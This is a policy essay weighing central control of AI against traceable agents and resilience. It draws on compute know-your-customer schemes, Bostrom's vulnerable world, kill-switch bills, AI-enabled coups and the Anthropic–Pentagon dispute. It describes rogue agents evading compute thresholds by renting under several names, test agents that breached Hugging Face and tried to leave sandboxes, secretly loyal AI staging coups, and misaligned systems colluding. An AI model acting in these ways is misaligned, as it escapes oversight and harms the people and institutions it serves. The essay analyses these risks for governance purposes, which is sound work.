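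But Hendrycks and colleagues oppose one form of central control, a single government project to build superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all mental work), because they think rival states would sabotage it. They are also wary of licensing AI developers. They argue that best practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up, so it may be better to make developers partly liable when someone uses their systems to cause great harm. Liability is consistent with the argument about punishment, since a large developer is easy to find and has money to lose.

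A register of chips shows where each chip is, but not who is renting it. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose filling that gap by adapting the know-your-customer rules that banks follow. Cloud companies already record how many hours customers use each chip, for billing, and can convert those hours into a total number of operations. A customer approaching a set total would have to supply its legal name, directors, owners and purpose. The provider would verify these details, keep records and report customers who matched a government-defined high-risk profile.

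Egan and Heim see two advantages in regulating cloud providers over controlling chip sales alone. A cloud provider can cut off a customer at any moment, whereas a government cannot retrieve a chip that has gone abroad. The provider can also get a rough idea of what a customer is doing from the type of chips, the way they are connected and the hours of use, without reading the customer's code or data.

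A footnote applies the idea to rogue agents. An AI system trying to copy itself might try to rent more computing power, and a rule that every customer must be a legitimate legal entity would block it. An agent has no passport or certificate of incorporation, so it would need a stolen identity or a human to pose as the customer.

A rogue AI could avoid notice by staying below the threshold. Egan and Heim suggest initially setting it at the amount of computing used to train models such as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Sastry and colleagues put that at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. On their assumptions about chip speed and typical use, a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, enough to run many open-weight models, would take about 270 years to reach the threshold. A thousand such servers would take a little over three months, but an agent could rent them from different companies under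 different names. Egan and Heim expect human customers to try this too. They suggest that providers share information to catch it, though American competition law may restrict this.

Egan and Heim's scheme is mainly meant to catch people training powerful models, and it does not cover the computing used to run them. A rule aimed at rogue agents would need a far lower threshold, perhaps as low as a single server. But Egan and Heim argue against checking everyone who develops AI, because the government would collect too much information to be useful and the burden on industry would be heavy. Their scheme would therefore probably miss a small rogue agent, and a version strict enough to catch one would be open to the same objections.

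### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

The most general argument for going further comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one by luck rather than by care.

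Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. Making a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Scientists could not have kept the secret for long, and no government could have collected all the glass. He expects that people would have accepted police raids, networks of informants and constant surveillance after a few cities were destroyed.

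The hypothesis itself is more exact. It holds that, if technology keeps developing, at some point it will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

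- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99% of people strongly disapprove of what they are doing.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- People have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

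He then distinguishes four ways in which a technology could make such a world vulnerable:

- Type 1, "easy nukes": mass destruction becomes so easy that somebody in the apocalyptic residual carries it out.
- Type 2a, "safe first strike": a few powerful actors, usually states, have strong incentives to use a hugely destructive technology.
- Type 2b, "worse global warming": a great many people each gain from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up to devastation.
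- Type 0, "surprising strangelets": a technology has a hidden flaw, and careful people who mean no harm set off a disaster. (Strangelets are a hypothetical form of matter that might convert the whole planet.)

Bostrom considers four responses. Stopping all technological development would itself be a catastrophe, though delaying the most dangerous work could buy time. Changing people's motives would not achieve much. Even halving the "apocalyptic residual" (the people willing to destroy civilization) might reduce the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5% or 10%, because a handful of people could be enough to cause it. That leaves preventive policing good enough to stop almost any individual, and global governance strong enough to restrain states. The world might need both, since a state that refused to police its own population could endanger everyone else.

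### The freedom tag and Bostrom's warnings

Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show how far such policing might go. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station" watches the feed and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Software blurs intimate body parts, and other people and programs monitor the officers for abuse. The names suggest that Bostrom was not promoting the system.

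He calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of its economic output if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, or about $1.1 trillion for eight billion people. The $140 is a price the system might reach as cameras, data storage and AI get cheaper, rather than an estimate of its cost in 2019. He thinks the system could even save money by nearly eliminating many crimes.

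Bostrom also argues that waiting for proof of danger could be a mistake, because building a reliable surveillance system would take years, while a dangerous discovery might give only days or hours of warning. One option is to build the system early and leave most of it switched off. But he concedes that this would make "turnkey totalitarianism" possible, since a later government could use the system as soon as it took over. He suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before the system can operate, and says that whether this would work needs further study.

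Bostrom also warns that surveillance could help despots put down rebellions and let an intolerant majority hunt down people with unpopular beliefs. If a harmful ideology took control of a world government, people might never get the chance to show that there was a better way. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, although he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He claims only to have found one reason for stronger policing and global governance, which should count roughly in proportion to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He expressly declines to say whether that reason outweighs the objections.

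### How well rogue agents fit the hypothesis

Rogue agents fit parts of this argument well. Bostrom worries about people whom no punishment can deter, and a court cannot imprison a program. An agent could also do great damage without aiming to destroy anything, while pursuing money or a badly specified task.

Profit-seeking agents fit the "worse global warming" pattern too. Each owner who launches one might gain a little while adding slightly to fraud and spam. Bostrom thinks most problems of this kind need no extra surveillance, because the authorities can hold those responsible to account afterwards. He makes an exception for an invention, perhaps a cryptocurrency scheme, that makes criminal enterprises much easier to expand. An agent that holds its own wallet and pays for its own copies comes close to that description.

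The fit is much worse on the scale of harm. Devastation in Bostrom's sense could mean more than a billion deaths, whereas the July breach was a break-in at one company. A thousand copies of an agent that sends phishing emails would be a serious crime problem but would fall far short of his threshold. Rogue agents would reach it only if they could do something like design and release a pandemic virus, and a model with that ability would also be dangerous if it obeyed its owner.

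Rogue agents also differ from easy nukes in what they need. Bostrom turns to mass surveillance because easy nukes need only glass, metal and batteries, which are everywhere. He accepts that restricting materials works well against some lesser dangers that depend on scarce materials. If Sastry and colleagues are right that a few firms supply the important chips, AI is closer to real nuclear bombs, which need scarce materials, and monitoring the chips is an alternative to monitoring everybody. The case for mass surveillance gets stronger only as dangerous agents become able to run on ordinary computers.

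Even then, the freedom tag would be the wrong tool for monitoring rogue AI. Bostrom expects it to cover digital activity because its cameras would capture what people typed and what appeared on their screens. That might catch someone launching a rogue agent, but it would not show what a copy of that agent was doing in a data centre with nobody at the keyboard.

### Shutdown powers after the July incident

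Lawmakers in 2026 made a much narrower argument. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Ted Lieu considers his AI Kill Switch Act necessary to prevent AI systems from causing "catastrophic harm". According to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), the Stop Rogue AI Act also targets potentially dangerous agents.

Both bills assume that somebody already controls the computers and can switch the agent off. A supporter who cites the July incident as a reason for licensing also has to claim that future agents will leave their developers' machines. The July agents did not move their weights off those machines.

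### What the argument has to assume

Supporters of central control first have to show that the controls would stop an agent from getting or keeping computing power. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examined what seems the simplest control, cutting off the electricity. They found that American officials could not do it both quickly and lawfully. The authorities might not know where the agent was running, and in two recent events on-site backup power kept data centres going after they lost their grid connection. Even in the most suitable case, a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials have identified, Colgan and colleagues think a court order is more realistic than cutting the power. One of them, Robert Trager, also contributed to the 2024 work on governing computing power, so the criticism does not come only from opponents.

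The argument also depends on having a controller that people can trust for as long as the powers last. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) objects that kill-switch proposals don't make clear who would give the order, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Sastry and colleagues recommend court review, internal inspectors, whistleblower protection, public reports and a review at least once a year of whether the rules still make sense. All of these safeguards depend on courts and legislatures staying independent of whoever runs the controls. Without that independence, licensing might still stop rogue agents, but it would give the government or its favoured companies leverage over everyone who needed computing power.

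Finally, the case for central control requires that milder measures be inadequate. Bostrom himself would begin with partial measures, such as background checks in certain biology laboratories and stricter customer checks by their suppliers. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that senators at a hearing on 30 September 2026 discussed how liability could apply to developers. Liability would be far less intrusive than licensing. The July incident is weak evidence that such measures have failed, because hardly anyone had tried them. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test when they first noticed suspicious activity, without any new government power.

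## The case that central control is the greater danger

Critics of central control think the people who hold licensing and shutdown powers would be a bigger threat than rogue agents. Firms may soon rely on agents for most of their buying, hiring and coding. If they do, an official who decides which agents may run, on whose machines and for whom could cripple almost any business. The same official would have power over speech, because people would increasingly use agents to find information, write and publish. A government could suppress a newspaper by cancelling its agent registrations instead of censoring its articles.

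Critics add that AI could remove an old limit on rulers. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey, whereas an army of machines would refuse only if someone had built it to. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite unit would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

On this view, people can usually recover from what a rogue agent does, but a government that controls the AI might be able to stop anyone from ever removing it from power. The comparison is less persuasive if rogue agents could cause deaths on the scale Bostrom has in mind.

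### Howard's argument against licensing

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made an early version of this case in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and possibly licences to build or release them.

Howard argues that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen: nobody can guarantee that its users will do no harm. A regulator who requires that guarantee has to deny the public access to the model itself and allow only a restricted service, such as a chatbot. People inside the developer can still study and modify the full model's weights and use it to build a better one, so their lead grows. Outsiders who want to catch up must steal the weights, pay to train their own model (about $100 million for GPT-4, by Howard's figure) or get into the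 government departments that make the decisions. He warns that a licensing board would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

Howard thinks enforcement would make matters worse. Gamers own chips that can also train AI, and volunteers could pool them over the internet, as they already have for scientific projects such as Folding@home. A rule that prevented this would have to cover home computers. He concludes that full compliance would require surveilling every computer in the world and bombing unauthorised data centres.

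That claim goes too far when applied to training leading models. Home internet connections are much slower than the links inside a data centre, and the chips that Sastry and colleagues want to monitor are a tiny share of all chips. Howard's point is stronger for agents that run on models anyone can already download, because a rule strict enough to catch one on a single server would affect many ordinary users.

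Howard's warning applies only if AI becomes extremely powerful. He thought licensing would be unnecessary but tolerable if progress stalled. He also thought there was plenty of time, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%. AI has since advanced much faster than that forecast implied, which weakens his advice to wait but makes his warning more relevant.

Howard's alternative is to regulate what people do with AI. Governments would set rules for high-risk applications such as medicine, hold users responsible for harm, and require anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it. They would also protect the infrastructure itself, including machines that print DNA. Howard reasons that a model cannot hurt anyone until somebody uses it, so developing one is harmless. The July incident challenges this position because OpenAI's research model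 did damage during a test. Howard could reply that a test is a use, but rules for medical or financial applications would not have covered that test.

### How a small group could seize power with AI

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes more precisely how AI could help a few people, or even one, take over an established democracy. It considers systems that outperform people across a broad range of work and sets out three mechanisms.

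In the first, a head of state or a general replaces human staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to that one person. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse an illegal order, but a leader who no longer needs them doesn't have to persuade them.

The second mechanism is a hidden loyalty, in which someone senior at an AI developer trains a system to serve them secretly. The system passes its security tests, the armed forces install it in their robots, and it later carries out a coup. This route needs very few conspirators. If AI systems help build their successors, they might also pass the loyalty on to them.

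The third is exclusive access, where the leaders of an AI project, or the officials who supervise it, keep the strongest systems for themselves and use them to design weapons, plan strategy, persuade people and break into computers. Over time they could gain enough power for a coup.

Licensing could make exclusive access more likely, since it limits who may build or hold the best models. Davidson and colleagues still want governments to oversee the leading projects more closely, adopt principles for their own use of AI, and buy critical systems from more than one supplier. They want developers to set and enforce rules against using AI for a coup, including in government contracts, to audit systems for secret loyalties, and to share strong capabilities with several independent parties.

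This is quite different from Howard's programme. Customers can't detect a loyalty that a developer has concealed in its chatbot, so somebody has to inspect the developer. The FRONTIER Act's independent audits and the SAFE AI draft's resident evaluators could help. The MONITOR Act's power to approve each release is harder to defend on these grounds, because officials who delay a model's release might keep access to it themselves. A shutdown power might stop a company's coup, but it might also let a president disable everyone else's AI.

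### Agent identifiers and surveillance

An agent that runs someone's errands may know about their illnesses, debts, travel and relationships. A register that linked the agent to its owner would contain little of this. But if every website and bank recorded the agent's identifier, anyone who could combine their records would have a detailed account of the owner's life.

Critics of agent identifiers worry especially about schemes in which an agency checks that an agent is safe before issuing its identifier. An agent's behaviour depends on its model, its instructions and the information it holds, so a thorough check would have to cover all of them. In a country with independent courts, the law could restrict who sees the results, but most people live in countries without such reliable protection. There, a register of the results could give the government a searchable record of its citizens'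 private affairs. Some critics would therefore require identifiers only for the agents of companies and public bodies, and let the authorities identify a private individual behind an agent only with a court order.

Researchers who work on tracking agents share much of this concern. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier might come with an "agent card" that names the user and lists the goals the user has set. The paper warns that once agents do much of what people now do for themselves, information about agents may amount to information about their users. Agents may be easier to watch than people, because the company that runs an agent can see all its inputs and outputs.

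They also see a danger in using cloud companies and websites as enforcers. A handful of firms supply most cloud computing, so monitoring their customers would mean monitoring much of society. And if useful services admitted only agents from certified companies, independent agents would become useless even without a ban, and people would be under strong pressure to use the certified companies, however much data those companies logged.

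Chan and colleagues suggest several limits:

- Companies would collect more data only where an agent's work is riskier.
- Regulators would normally see totals or records without names. They would get a named person's records only by showing a compelling need, getting an outside adjudicator's approval, or both.
- Standards would start as voluntary, and would concentrate on businesses and on dangerous services such as laboratories that handle pathogens.
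- A non-profit body could certify identifiers free of charge, as Let's Encrypt does for secure websites.

They do not call for immediate adoption of any of the measures, and concede that voluntary standards might miss malicious users. An exemption for personal agents has a similar weakness, because a rogue agent could pose as somebody's shopping assistant. Estonia's draft would instead start with individuals, although registration would be optional. A later government could make it compulsory, much as governments have extended counter-terrorism databases.

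### The Kill Switch Act and the political right

The AI Kill Switch Act has a Republican co-sponsor, but some conservatives distrust it. In *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, a column for the conservative site Townhall, Charles (2026) jokes that the bill is meant to stop Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. According to the headline, the government could shut down AI "on a whim". Charles mentions the Trump administration's separate objection that onerous rules could make American companies less competitive.

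"On a whim" overstates the power in the bill, because the Secretary of Homeland Security would first have to determine that a covered incident had occurred. But the bill defines such incidents so broadly that a hostile Secretary could probably find one at almost any large AI company.

The power to suspend a single account may be a bigger threat to free speech than the power to shut down a whole model. Millions of customers would notice if a popular model stopped working, but few people would notice if a campaign group lost its access.

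### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The federal government has already used a national-security power against a leading AI company. Anthropic sold its model Claude to the Defense Department under contracts that prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. In late February, he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the appeals court's opinion at length.

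The government did much more than end a contract. Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) quotes Hegseth's announcement that no military contractor or supplier could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes that let the government exclude a supplier and restrict its role in other contractors' work. According to Lawfare, only one earlier use of these powers had been publicly reported.

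Officials argued that Anthropic might interfere with software the military depended on. They cited its ability to alter Claude's guardrails and weights, and an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no back door or remote off switch.

The two designations went to different courts, and in California Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for protected speech and denied it a fair process. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the official record behind the government's actions "slim". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Pentagon kept seeking work with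 Anthropic after the designation, which Lin thought inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means, as MeriTalk notes.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute in that case covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that this requires no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The lack of a remote switch did not rule out that risk, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. The majority also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

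Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside neighbouring words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it means deliberate subversion, which would not include a supplier openly enforcing its own terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The rulings are legally compatible, since the California statute has a narrower definition and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of it. They are harder to reconcile on why the government acted. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s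 Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Congress may also intervene. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) describes language in a pending defence bill that would stop the government from designating an American company for declining contract terms.

Civil-liberties groups from across the political spectrum filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the libertarian Cato Institute, as well as from employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google.

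Critics of central control can fairly cite the dispute as evidence that a government will use a power meant for security threats to pressure an AI supplier over contract terms. The dispute also shows the risk of relying on courts. The designations took effect in March, and Anthropic waited almost six months for its first final ruling. In April, the appeals court had refused to suspend the other designation, describing the financial harm to one company as "relatively contained" beside the military's needs during an active conflict. Anthropic had presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

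But this dispute was about what the government buys. Anthropic could still sell Claude to the public, and the department had an ordinary reason to want a supplier that would not limit lawful operations. An official who could refuse to license a model would have much more leverage, because a developer refused a licence would lose all its customers. The case can't show whether officials would misuse that power, but it makes the possibility harder to dismiss.

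It also complicates the advice from Davidson and colleagues that developers put rules against misuse into government contracts, because on the majority's reading a developer that did so could risk designation. Yet the Pentagon's worry that a supplier might secretly change a model the military relies on resembles the concern about hidden loyalties in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Buying from several suppliers would ease both problems, since neither side could coerce the other so easily.

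### Private power under weak control

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington case. It argues that officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how the country fights, and that a supplier embedded in military systems should not have a "private veto" over lawful operations. People who approve of Anthropic's two restrictions can still see a problem, because the company chose them and could drop them, and voters cannot remove its executives.

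Leaving AI companies alone would not spread power evenly, either. Howard himself describes how data, chips and better models already help large companies pull further ahead. Company leaders are also best placed to build a hidden loyalty into an AI system, which would be easier if no outsider inspected their work. Self-sovereign agents could concentrate power too. Under the "taxation" arrangement that Qu and colleagues describe, one developer might collect income from thousands of copies of an agent that no government could shut down.

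The two risks may also increase each other. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *AI-enabled coups*, argues that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust AI systems to seize power and could not easily use people to keep those systems in check. Misaligned systems could then take power for themselves. If so, an audit for hidden loyalties would reduce both dangers, because auditors would look for concealed aims whether a person planted them or they emerged by accident in training.

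## The case for traceable agents and stronger defences without a central controller

Some writers think rogue agents are a real danger but don't want one authority deciding which AI systems may run. Some of them would make agents traceable, so that a bank or a court could identify who is responsible for one. Others would strengthen the things an agent might attack, so that it matters less who launched it. Most decisions would stay with separate businesses, software projects and public bodies, although several of these writers would keep some central power in reserve.

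### Ball's argument against a ban

In *On the Loose* (2026), an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball argues that self-sovereign agents are inevitable. Some may escape from an AI company during training or testing. People will release others on purpose, and Ball has met people who say they plan to, including a few who are wealthy. Training AI to behave well would not prevent this, because nobody can impose that training on every AI company in the world. He thinks no regulation would prevent it either, including a ban on open-weight models.

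Even if the law cannot keep these agents from existing, it can influence how they earn money. Ball expects a total ban to push them into crime, since banned agents could not earn money legally. He compares this to the War on Drugs, arguing that prohibition worsened the harms of producing, selling and using drugs. He would rather concentrate on criminal agents and let law-abiding ones trade.

The comparison with drug dealers is imperfect, because their customers keep buying even when drugs are illegal, while a self-sovereign agent has to pay its computing bill, and some agents that a ban shut out of honest work would run out of money. A ban might therefore leave fewer agents but a higher share of them committing crimes, and nobody knows which effect would be larger. If honest gig work pays as badly as Ball expects, access to the legal economy would also be a weak incentive to stay honest unless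 criminal agents had a good chance of losing it.

Ball proposes giving every agent a persistent identifier, much like a Social Security number. An agent that worked for someone would be linked to that person, often by law, and everyone it dealt with could see whose agent it was. If an agent with no human user committed crimes, businesses would blacklist it and freeze its assets. If it obeyed the law, it could keep trading, though Ball would restrict it from buying property or operating machinery such as bulldozers.

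An agent could presumably escape a blacklist by making a new copy of itself. Ball considers tying identifiers to the underlying model, so that enough crimes by copies of one model would shut out all its self-sovereign copies. He thinks this would give the AI systems that do research at AI companies a reason to make their successors behave well. It would also punish copies that had done nothing wrong.

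Ball insists that people must still be able to speak anonymously. They could keep anonymous social-media accounts, and the system might confirm that an account belonged to a human without revealing which one. He would not let anyone rent large-scale computing power or order synthetic DNA anonymously. But he accepts that the scheme would also require unique identifiers for human users, which makes it much more than a register of software.

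Nobody has built anything like this. Ball expects a federally led effort to fail, because he considers the government incompetent and because Americans distrust federal identity schemes. He suggests a start-up or non-profit might do better, with government as a partner.

### A voluntary scheme with stricter checks for riskier actions

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose a scheme that companies could start without a new law or agency. It came out of an August workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators. Hendrycks also co-wrote the proposal to license AI chips, so he presumably sees the two proposals as compatible.

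The scheme is modelled on identity documents, which people need to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. Similarly, an agent might be able to make a minor purchase without identifying itself, but have to do so, and perhaps supply more information, before opening a bank account, renting AI chips or making biological materials.

An agent would get an identifier by registering with a third party, which would record its principal. The identifier would be a stable pseudonym that, like a licence plate, distinguishes the agent without revealing its principal. The registry would also hold a profile listing the models the agent runs on, how they performed in tests, who provides the agent and what its principal has authorised. A business could ignore the identifier, check only that it exists, or ask for parts of the profile. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive parts and disclose them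 through a legal process if the agent did harm.

Agents are harder to register than people because they can split, copy themselves and merge. Hadfield and colleagues want a system that can trace an agent's ancestry, whether the agent lasts 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

They also consider limits on agents' access to payments, including which transactions an agent may make and how banks freeze accounts linked to rogue agents. They warn that if the limits are too strict, agents may turn to cryptocurrency, where nobody can reverse a payment. They think extending know-your-customer rules across the economy would be onerous and hard to do uniformly, so they would rather start with AI companies training their agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly tells them to use it. That could work for company-hosted models, but anyone running an open-weight model could train the refusal away.

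Under the proposal, each AI company would also regularly publish a "model deployment card", perhaps every quarter. The card would describe how the company's models behave in use, including how often agents inside the company cheat or try to escape. A quarterly report might have come too late to prevent the July breach, but earlier ones could have shown outsiders whether OpenAI's agents had been trying to leave their sandboxes.

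### Agents with no principal

The two proposals differ most over agents that nobody owns. Under Hadfield and colleagues' scheme, such an agent could not get an identifier. It could still deal with businesses that didn't ask for one, but it would struggle to open a bank account or rent chips. Ball would give the agent an identifier and let it trade.

Excluding ownerless agents from banks would push them towards cryptocurrency, which Hadfield and colleagues consider a particularly dangerous route to wealth. If banks admitted them, a victim could claim only what the agent had in its account. Requiring such agents to deposit money in advance to cover damage would reduce this problem, but Ball does not suggest it.

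A new kind of company, owned by humans but run only by agents, might narrow the gap. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed such a legal entity, and Delaware has introduced a similar proposal. A victim could sue the company, which could also serve as the agent's principal. Hadfield and colleagues discuss the idea without endorsing it, noting that people might use it to shift their own liability onto an agent and that existing law may be enough.

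### Whether identification would stay voluntary

The Social Security number is an awkward model for anyone worried about function creep, the use of a power or database for purposes other than the one that justified it. The United States created the number in 1936 to record workers' earnings. From 1946, new cards carried a notice that they were not for identification. The tax authorities adopted the number in the 1960s, and banks and employers began asking for it too. The government dropped the notice from new cards in 1972.

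Agent identifiers could spread in a similar way without any government order. Once most banks refused unidentified agents, a bank that still accepted them would attract those the others had turned away, and so have a strong reason to refuse them too. Online shops and cloud companies would face the same pressure. Chan and colleagues' warning about certified agents applies here, because an unregistered agent that no useful service admits would be effectively banned.

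Hadfield and colleagues are partly counting on this kind of pressure. They hope that once one AI company publishes deployment cards, others will feel obliged to follow, and they want it to become standard for an agent's profile to name its principal. They also acknowledge that people may have to prove they are not agents. Someone who has never used an agent could therefore have to show identification to a website that previously required none.

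They reply that most everyday transactions would need little or no identification, and that registries should collect little data and follow clear rules on who may use it. Ball would protect anonymous speech in the design from the start. These safeguards might restrain a registry, but they would not stop a shop or social network from demanding more information than it needed. A law could limit what businesses may ask for, but supporters of a voluntary scheme would then need the legislature to restrain it, though not to run it.

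### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, would put more effort into protecting what agents might attack. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they contrast nonproliferation with resilience. Nonproliferation means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences, export controls or a ban on open-weight models. Resilience means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong, whoever or whatever caused it.

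The argument starts from the fact that a model often cannot tell whether a request is harmful. A criminal planning to trick an employee might ask for a summary of the employee's public posts and then for a persuasive email, but a marketing department might ask for the same things. A model that refused all such requests would be useless, so the better defences are email filters, browsers that block malicious websites, and staff training. These defences work the same way if a misaligned agent sends the email.

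Narayanan and Kapoor also think restrictions would be hard to enforce and would make failures worse. Many organisations know how to build capable models, and the cost keeps falling, so a regulator would have to monitor more and more computers. If most businesses relied on a few approved models, a flaw in one model would affect every business that used it, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

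The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) argues that restrictions could delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most, because open-weight models are only that far behind the best closed ones. It asks supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop, since otherwise each advance in AI will justify a new government power. In the 1990s, the US government restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later relaxed the rules, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

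Kapoor and Narayanan write that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. Sastry and colleagues would presumably answer that advanced chips are one. They disagree less than it seems, because chips are a bottleneck mainly for training the strongest models, and Sastry and colleagues agree that running a copy takes little hardware. Kapoor and Narayanan have the stronger argument when a rogue agent uses weights that are already public.

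Narayanan and Kapoor's view of misalignment has held up less well. In 2025 they called catastrophic misalignment speculative, partly because they expected a badly behaved system to fail low-stakes tests before anyone trusted it with important work. In July 2026 the agents did their damage during a test. But the breach also supports the case for resilience, since Hugging Face detected the agents and cut them off before OpenAI knew about the break-in.

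Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some resilience measures could backfire. Better warning systems and protection for whistleblowers would help in any case. Promoting open models and competition would spread power more widely but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend promoting both cautiously and being ready to change course.

### Buterin's case for defensive technology

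Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to speed up technologies that are more useful for protection than for attack, as long as they don't give a central authority more power. In *d/acc* (2025), he argues that democracy does best when defence is easy, and that when defence is hard, people either fight constantly or accept a ruler who promises to protect them.

This is also a reply to Bostrom. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin describes a choice between hunting down all the wolves and armouring the sheep. Universal surveillance is the first approach, and he warns that a powerful AI could take it over and use it to attack. He would rather make the world less vulnerable, so that finding every attacker matters less.

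Buterin's main example is defending against an engineered disease, which doesn't require knowing who released it. He guesses that cleaner indoor air could cut transmission by a factor of four, rapid testing and quarantine by three, and stronger immune defences by 1.5, which multiply to a factor of 18. Someone with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so an 18-fold cut would leave at most about one new infection per case, and outbreaks would stop growing. His range for the combined reduction is 10 to 20, however, and a tenfold cut would not be enough for measles.

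He is similarly optimistic about computer security. An attacker with a better bug-finding AI than everyone else would have the advantage for a while. But if software developers had equally good tools, they could find the dangerous bugs before releasing their code, and attackers would have little left to find.

To encourage this work, Buterin would make people liable for harm caused by AI, starting with whoever uses it. He also suggests liability for the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe. That would give hospitals, laboratories and cloud companies a reason to secure their systems, though it would also punish some victims of a break-in.

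*Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI would be designing these defences, and that the best systems could produce poor defences or none if they were misaligned and cooperating. Buterin's plan therefore needs several strong AI systems that do not share aims. He agrees that defence is unrealistic if one developer gets far ahead, so he wants AI abilities to spread.

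### Open-weight models after the Hugging Face breach

The July breach gave supporters of open-weight models a practical example. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recounts that staff first tried to analyse the attack logs with leading commercial models. The requests contained many real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, which it ran on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen passwords or attack data left the company's systems.

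The software developer Simon Willison thinks the incident is the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Ball goes further and finds it plausible that people should want more open-weight models for self-defence. Hugging Face, whose business includes hosting open-weight models, says the incident is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

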